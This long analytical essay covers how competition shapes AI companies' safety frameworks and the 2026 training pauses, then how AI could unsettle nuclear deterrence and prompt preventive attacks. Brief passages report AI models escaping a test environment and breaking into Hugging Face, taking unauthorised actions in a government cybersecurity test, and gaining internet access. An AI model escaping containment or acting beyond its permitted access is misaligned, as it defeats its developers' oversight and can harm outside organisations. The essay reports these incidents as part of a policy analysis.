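OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises that the company won't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall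 risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause within days. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the basis of its approach to severe risks, though it announced a revision in August.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. When the company decides whether a model that someone could misuse is safe enough to release, it considers how capable and how well protected other public models are. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. The company may also consider its protection against theft adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

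This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a criminal needs only one with weak safeguards. If all three have weak safeguards, no company can reduce the danger by strengthening its own, because the criminal can use another model. The criminal would have no easy option if all three companies strengthened their safeguards.

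Anthropic has made the largest change. Its original policy required it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment in an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

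The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, gives the same reason at more length. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore distinguishes the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

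Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term covers models that could roughly replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

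Neither promise applies to a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is where the pressure to hurry is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it. The promise to use a lead for safety is limited by the size of the lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The promise to match careful competitors could do more good if the race is a stag hunt. But Anthropic would need strong evidence of what its rivals do in private, and they would need to trust its judgement of that evidence.

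The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments". "Backsliding" is a fair description of Anthropic's change if the company would have kept its old promise under pressure. If Anthropic would have abandoned the promise as soon as it became difficult to keep, the new policy has weaker wording but is also more honest.

### Shorter reviews and changes to testing

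A company can test less without breaking its promises. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing its GPT-4 model in 2023. The race models would predict this, but OpenAI was also automating more of its testing, and an automated review can be shorter without being worse.

Disputes about staff are even harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Several leaders of OpenAI's safety work left around that time, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Such departures could weaken a company's testing, but they don't show that it dropped any particular test.

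OpenAI has said that before the summer of 2026, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every training run in which a model could use software tools. It expanded its monitoring after some of its models escaped a test environment that July and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI may have monitored too little because it was in a hurry, or because it misjudged where the danger was.

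Some of Anthropic's changes have explanations that don't involve rivals. In October 2024 it raised the maximum time between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six, because it found that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risks the standard was meant to address. Both changes saved effort, which helps a company compete, but Anthropic might have made them even without competitors.

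### Employees and chief executives call for a slower pace

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

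The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say competition puts companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if assurance would be enough to make both slow down, their position is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

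These statements are good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure. The signatories know more than outsiders about schedules and budgets, and they publicly admitted that their own employers might not slow down when they should. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Still, the people who felt the most pressure were probably the most likely to sign, and someone can feel pressure without skipping a test because of it.

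These statements also serve the people who make them. A company that says it can't slow down alone can avoid blame for carrying on. Leaders who warn that their product may soon be too powerful to control are also telling investors how powerful it is. Leading companies could benefit from the proposed remedies too, especially if they help to design them. Amodei wants the US government to let frontier developers coordinate despite antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

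Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would then set the limits for everyone (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). As the head of a smaller competitor, he also has a self-interested reason to oppose rules written by larger rivals.

But self-interest doesn't fully explain the September calls, since the executives could have said nothing if they had wanted only to please investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell in the week of the calls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay its share sale. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) argues that financial pressure pushes companies to move faster, because investors expect steadily better models and companies have to earn a return on a planned investment in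 AI of more than $7 trillion over five years.

Altman also wrote that competitive pressure could never justify recklessness, and that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. If he is right, competition doesn't fully excuse companies that neglect safety.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced four pauses or delays between August and November 2026. Some affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The last affected pretraining, the initial stage of building a model.

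| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking |
| Anthropic, announced around 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by a model in a British government cybersecurity test |
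| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the most detail about costs. OpenAI said that new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. After the two-week pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If computing power limits that activity, a company with a fixed supply can do about a sixth less of it. The rules can also interrupt work at any time, because staff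 are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

The pause that began on 20 September, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, was shorter but covered evaluation as well as training. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would slow OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI.

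Anthropic's pause in the summer is harder to interpret. In mid-August the company said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies had begun competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

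In November Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model until January at the earliest. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If a rival were three months behind and kept its pace, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. Against a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter. Anthropic could recover some of this if the extra safety work prevented later delays.

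*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei proposed that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter wait may partly reflect caution about a new procedure, but it also suggests that a company will accept a much longer delay if its rivals have to do the same.

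Companies seem to have held back fewer models that were ready for sale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company slowed the release of Astra, which later became the first model it placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given some models to selected partners first. News reports disagree about Anthropic's decision in November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Ortutay describes a delay in training. A company loses sales immediately when it holds back a finished model, but a training delay may not affect sales for months.

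It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused during the summer, which limited what either could gain from the other's pause. Both kept selling their existing products. The clearest possible gain was financial. OpenAI put off its share sale, while Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, and Anthropic might have raised as much anyway.

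### Can competition make AI safer?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also push companies towards safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut safety is "very real", and that a safety-minded company at the front also speeds up the whole field.

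This account comes from a chief executive defending his company's strategy, and he gives no figures for the revenue he says Anthropic has given up. But a claim about OpenAI gives it some support. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that loses them by being careless may fall behind.

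Customers reward the kinds of safety they can see. If an AI system deletes a company's files, the company can switch suppliers. But it can't easily tell whether a supplier monitored its training runs properly, and it may never find out if a faulty model harms someone else. Mills reports that some customers regard open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as both safer and cheaper. A developer that slows down could lose those customers even if its models were becoming safer.

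Insurers could charge careless developers more, and a developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it. Insurance should work best for common, moderate losses such as data breaches, because insurers can set prices from past claims. They have no such history for a catastrophe, and a large enough one could bankrupt both the developer and its insurer. These incentives may therefore make ordinary failures rarer but do little to reduce the worst risks.

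The evidence from investors is mixed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, which makes it hard to claim that investors always punish restraint. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may have made the company look more valuable. Investors may also have liked Amodei's proposals for rules that would bind its competitors. AI stocks fell in September after calls to slow the whole industry, and investors could sensibly have reacted differently to those calls than to one company's delay.

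Competition for a good reputation also depends on people being able to check what companies do, because otherwise a company can earn much of the credit for a pause without becoming much safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", with companies using the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

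### How much of this was caused by rivals?

The best evidence that competition weakened safety is Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause. The company changed the promise because it expected pressure, but wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". It also said that specific lists of controls had proved too rigid, which would have been a reason to rewrite other parts of the policy even without competition.

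The pauses show that AI companies could slow down despite competition. Semafor reported that, around the time of the February change, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. But by the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down twice. Three of those four decisions followed an incident, so direct evidence of danger seems to have mattered more at those moments than fear of falling behind. Competition may still have made the pauses shorter or later, but nobody outside the companies can tell how long they would have lasted without rivals.

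Comparing many releases could help show whether competition is shortening tests. If it is, testing times should fall after a rival announces a strong model, and fall most at companies that are close behind. This would be difficult to establish because there are only a few frontier developers, their models keep changing, and automation is also making tests faster.

Anthropic's policy could eventually produce more direct evidence. It requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, and goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain how rivals' capabilities and safeguards affected its assessment. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. Such a report would be a written admission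 that Anthropic had accepted a danger partly because of what its competitors were doing.

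## Could AI push nuclear-armed states to strike or escalate first?

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused, they could watch their rivals and start again, but a country that waits too long in a nuclear crisis may have nothing left to respond with. It therefore depends on its second-strike capability, which means that enough of its weapons, commanders and communications would survive a first attack for it to retaliate. If both rivals have this capability, neither can win by attacking first, so neither has to hurry.

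Countries protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under netting. Rivals know where the silos are, so a country's ability to retaliate depends heavily on submarines and trucks, which rivals would have to find.

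In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways to remove a country's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defences that would stop whatever survived. AI might help with each, and an attacker could combine them.

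A country that fears such an attack can send its submarines to sea and its trucks out of their garrisons. It can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. In a severe crisis, it might strike first to destroy some of the weapons it expects its rival to use. Leaders who want peace may consider all of these steps if they think they would lose their deterrent by waiting.

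Launch on warning is dangerous because warnings can be false. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated the report as a malfunction. Leaders who are sure their submarines would survive can wait to see whether anything lands, but those who aren't have less than half an hour to decide whether to respond to a missile launched from another continent. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) estimates that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

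Dispersing weapons can also provoke an attack. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a country that can see its rival preparing to disperse weapons may want to strike before they leave their bases. Mobilisation had a similar effect in July 1914.

### How certain would an attacker need to be?

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its rival has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The rival's chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

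| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 99% |

An attacker couldn't rely on a 35% chance of destroying the whole submarine fleet, because at least one submarine would probably escape, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. But a 35% chance of losing the whole fleet is enough to frighten the defender. The defender can therefore feel pressure to disperse its forces or launch on warning well before anyone can carry out a disarming strike.

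The defender also has to guess how likely its rival is to find each submarine. Suppose its leaders believe the chance is probably 50%, but see a 10% chance that a secret breakthrough has raised it to 99.9%. By their estimate, they then face about a 10% chance of losing the fleet, and nearly all of that risk comes from a breakthrough that may not exist. Winter-Levy notes that this kind of progress could be hard to see from outside. A country that used AI to learn more from intelligence it already collected wouldn't have to build anything a rival could photograph.

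Real searches wouldn't be independent, because a sensor that can find one submarine will probably find others of the same design. The chance of finding all ten could therefore be much higher than 35%, and would be 90% if the searches always succeeded or failed together. But an attacker would also have to destroy the submarines, silos, trucks and bombers at nearly the same moment, without ever having rehearsed against the real targets.

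Hiding submarines better can greatly reduce the defender's risk of losing them all. If the chance of finding each submarine falls from 90% to 80%, the risk of losing all ten falls from 35% to 11%. Doubling the fleet to twenty would reduce the risk by about as much but cost far more.

### Could AI find the submarines?

Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI could meet the conditions for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. It could use radar satellites to look for the wakes submarines leave on the surface, and lidar satellites, which measure depth with pulses of light, to find submarines that aren't moving. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. AI would help design this equipment, steer the drones and pick out faint signals from many sensors at once.

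Fetter and Sankaran's figures suggest that satellite radar is poorly suited to finding submarines. A shallow, fast submarine makes surface waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if it were already aimed at the right area, but its images are about ten times coarser when it scans large areas. A submarine travelling at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, so better software can't help radar find it. Lidar doesn't rely on surface waves, and Pimpale says that some frequencies can detect submarines down to 200 metres, but it works only in clear weather.

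The size of the ocean also makes submarines hard to find. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within range of targets in Russia. Today's magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine only from a few hundred metres away. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even if future sensors had a range of 5 kilometres, watching the whole area continuously would take millions of floating platforms. Searching it once a day would take 10,000 flying drones or 100,000 underwater ones.

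Pimpale could reply that these numbers are large but not impossible, and that AI would make the drones cheap. However, a submarine moving at only 5 knots can travel more than 200 kilometres in a day, so a drone would have to keep up quietly with each submarine that a daily search found. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

Geography makes some countries' submarines easier to find than others'. Soviet submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking them, though it never came close to being able to destroy them all. American submarines can go straight into the open ocean from either coast, so a sensor that threatened China's fleet might do little against America's.

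### Could AI find the trucks?

AI looks better suited to finding mobile launchers. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a system to recognise them. In most public studies, an attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would also save warheads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that the United States and others had a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

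Ordinary cameras in orbit need daylight and reasonably clear skies, which they have about 30% of the time over land. Tracking trucks at night or through cloud requires radar. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that each additional military radar satellite would cost about $1 billion. Fetter and Sankaran report that a Finnish company now builds small ones for $5–10 million. But each of these can survey only about a hundredth as much area, so roughly matching one large satellite would take a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, which is at least half the 2007 estimate.

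In the 2021 doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated attacks that used radar satellites to track mobile missile launchers. Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald found that several countermeasures, all cheap or already available, could defeat such a system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

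Even a very accurate system for finding mobile missile launchers would make many mistakes, because there are so many other vehicles. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a system that wrongly identified 0.01% of them as launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. The defender can also disguise its launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on one that looked from the outside like a common lorry, at a time when hundreds of thousands of those lorries were on the country's roads.

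An attacker might also trust its system too much. In 2021, the US Air Force tested an experimental AI that had learned to recognise a single missile seen at an angle. When it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. AI has improved a lot since then, but a rival has good reason to save its best disguises for a real war, so an attacker still couldn't be sure that it had tested its system against them.

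### Can AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale's main argument is that the cost of preparing a disarming strike on the necessary scale, rather than any law of physics, has prevented one. Much of that cost is the pay of engineers, lawyers and administrators, whose work AI could do. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country without comparable AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

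Pimpale's figures support a smaller reduction. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, 31–51% of the cost would remain, so the total would fall by a half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect this. A device that determines which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military suppliers also pay for paperwork and staff with security clearances.

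Missile defence is the hardest test of the argument. After a first strike, an attacker would need to shoot down any missiles the other side managed to launch. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so it is cheaper to add missiles than to stop them. A tenfold fall in the price of interceptors would only make the two equal, and it would take a hundredfold fall, to $100,000, to fully reverse the advantage.

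The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. Interceptors in orbit are constantly moving, so most will be in the wrong place when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million. If that estimate is right, the tens of thousands of interceptors that Pimpale has in mind might stop a few dozen such missiles launched together from one area. That could be enough only after a very successful first strike.

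Pimpale also thinks AI could weaken the moral barrier to using nuclear weapons. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so they carried very powerful warheads, and an attack on silos would have killed millions through radioactive fallout. Missiles that land within metres of their targets could carry much smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands. That would still be an enormous number of people to kill, and the plan would be untested.

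An attacker might try to cut a country's leaders off from their weapons if that seems easier than destroying the weapons. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way to do this, and the hardest to assess. Even a short delay in the leaders' orders could give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and missile trucks. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and countries use several separate networks. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves are simple and have no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly.

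Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker has to solve all of these problems at once, so the defender only has to keep one of them unsolved. Their case is strongest for submarines in the open ocean and weaker for a country with few weapons, narrow routes to the sea and little AI of its own. According to the forum essay, China could use its own AI to keep its deterrent safe, but Russia might fall steadily further behind, and smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

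The speed of AI progress could also undermine their conclusion. Winter-Levy says the key question is whether AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. If it does, one side could be unusually vulnerable for a time, and both sides would know it was temporary. Slow budgeting and cautious generals would delay the attacker too, but the defender can't count on that.

### Is a partial advantage worth anything?

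Strategists disagree about whether a country gains anything by being able to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Many academics think it doesn't, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal could devastate the United States. American policy has long been based on the opposite view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

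A partial advantage can make a crisis more dangerous if leaders believe in damage limitation. Suppose a government counts only its own losses, and puts them at 100 if its rival strikes first, 90 if it strikes first itself and suffers retaliation, and 0 if there is no war. It should strike only if it is more than 90% sure that the rival is about to attack. If better tracking reduces the expected losses from retaliation from 90 to 60, the threshold falls to 60%. A government that was 70% sure would have waited before but would now attack. Its rival can work this out, and so has more reason to fear an attack and to prepare one.

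The calculation leaves out everything else that restrains leaders. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and chose not to attack. Lalwani also doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's weapons were.

### What might frightened governments do?

The defender's options are easier to carry out than a disarming strike, and the defender could begin them on suspicion alone. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They might also threaten each other's satellites, or try to sabotage a rival's AI before the rival's lead becomes too large.

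Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI capable of reliably finding submarines and mobile missiles would increase the incentive to strike first. Shanahan adds that the mere belief that a rival was reducing human control over its nuclear weapons could be destabilising.

Many ways of protecting a deterrent make accidents more likely. For example, missile trucks that drive faster are harder to hit but crash more often, and submarines that communicate less are harder to find but harder to call back. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government afraid of losing its leaders in a sudden attack might let more people order a launch. It might also build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless somebody keeps telling it not to. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its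 leaders died, though accounts differ on how automatic it was.

The two sides of this debate disagree more about the source of the danger than about the danger itself. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold because countries will respond to new threats, but they accept that those responses could lead to an expensive and frightening arms race.

### Which countries would take risks with AI?

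Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that whether AI pushes a country to strike or escalate first depends mainly on how confident the country is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident country can keep slow, familiar procedures and reject a fast but unreliable AI system, while one that expects to lose its leaders or weapons in the first few minutes may accept a higher risk of accidents to act faster.

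Horowitz thinks this could explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the most sensitive nuclear tasks, while Russia has taken an interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea and Pakistan might also find automation tempting, as might authoritarian leaders who don't trust their officers to obey a launch order.

If Horowitz is right, a country that gets better at tracking its rival's weapons may make itself less safe. The rival loses confidence that its weapons would survive an attack, so it automates more of its nuclear system than it otherwise would. Any resulting accident could hit the country that improved its tracking.

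The danger also depends on how well people's trust in a technology matches its quality. Horowitz describes three stages. Early on, people can trust the technology more than its performance justifies. Officials might then remove the human watch officers who could catch a false alarm, or take chances in a crisis because they believe their surveillance is better than it is. Later, after disappointments or accidents, people may trust the technology too little even though it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. A military that similarly distrusted a good warning system might not use it to expose a false alarm. Finally, with enough experience, people's trust should come to match the technology's performance.

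That last stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a satnav by using it every day, but a nuclear warning system could run for decades without anyone finding out how it would perform in a real attack. There have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers have to train the system on simulated ones. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust may be useful here, because it keeps people checking.

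AI could also make nuclear crises safer. If it detected a launch sooner, or recognised a false alarm faster, leaders would have more time to think. Uncrewed submarines that stayed at sea for months could give a country with few weapons a more reliable second strike, though with less human control. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites to make warning and communication systems much harder to destroy. They also suggest that AI could generate fake radio signals to hide real launchers among hundreds of decoys. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues more broadly that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", which helps countries deceive each other more than it helps them see.

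Horowitz acknowledges that no direct evidence yet settles these arguments, because countries have only begun to use AI in their nuclear systems. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any country intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. A year later, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems to process information faster. Policy may have changed, or Kimball may be counting tools that advise commanders, which Shanahan treated as a separate and more likely development.

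Neither account shows that AI has already led a country to put its weapons on higher alert. A country raising its alert level after a rival launched new tracking satellites would be better evidence, but other causes would be hard to rule out. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and both countries now have reasons unrelated to AI to change their forces.

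## Why might a state that wants only security attack or sabotage early?

In a nuclear crisis, a government may strike first because it expects an attack within hours. Even when nobody is about to attack, a government can have a reason to strike if it expects a rival to become much stronger and can't rely on that rival to stay peaceful afterwards.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys things both sides value, so there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason he gave for why states sometimes fail to reach one is the commitment problem, in which a state that will grow stronger can't guarantee that it will keep the bargain later, because no court can force a powerful state to honour a promise it made when it was weaker.

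### A promise the stronger side wouldn't keep

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in every period, such as control of a region and its trade. If the first state fights now, it expects to keep 0.4 in every period, after allowing for the damage of war and the chance of losing. It has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values each period at 90% of the one before. Fighting is therefore worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9), or 4.0.

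If the first state waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. The rival will then gain an advantage from AI, after which the first state can expect at most 0.3 per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.7, so the first state does better to fight.

The rival would much prefer peace. Suppose war would also leave it with 0.4 per period, a total of 4.0, and destroy the remaining 0.2. The rival would be willing to promise the first state 0.4 in every later period, because the first state would then get 4.6 and the rival 5.4, and both would be better off than in a war. But once AI has made the rival stronger, it can cut the first state's share to 0.3, and both states know this in advance.

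A smaller shift in power removes the incentive to attack early. If the first state could expect a share of 0.55 in later periods, waiting would be worth 5.95. Attacking and waiting are worth the same when that share is one-third.

The speed of the shift also matters. The rival can make up for a small loss of power with concessions today, but not for a large one, because it can't concede more than the whole prize. Suppose the amount that the first state could secure by fighting falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in two equal steps instead of one. After the first step, it could still fight for 0.35 per period, worth 3.5 in total, so the rival would have to leave it at least that much. If the rival concedes everything today, waiting is therefore worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 3.5, or 4.15, which is more than the 4.0 from fighting now. Before the second step, waiting is worth up to 3.7 and fighting 3.5, so the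 first state waits again.

Caring more about the future makes war more attractive in this example. If the government were more short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.8, fighting would be worth 2.0 and waiting 2.2, so it would wait.

Doubt about the shift has the same effect. If the first state thought its later share might be either 0.3 or 0.55, it would have to be about 87% sure of 0.3 before fighting made sense. It would also have to believe that fighting could secure 0.4, but if the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, the value of fighting might be close to zero or negative.

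### How likely is a preventive attack?

A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before it becomes more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND uses the term broadly, to include missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when states might resort to such attacks over AGI.

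Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. In the example above, the expected shift determines the later share of 0.3, while the effectiveness and cost of an attack determine the 0.4. Beliefs about conflict determine whether the first state expects its rival to use its new strength, and a state that trusts its rival has much less reason to act early.

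The pressure to attack is high when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, though they gave no number. They found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly might already have better weapons, which would reduce its losses in an attack and make the attack more likely to work. It could also see that its advantage wouldn't last. Its leaders might want only safety and still fear what a hostile rival would do with the same technology.

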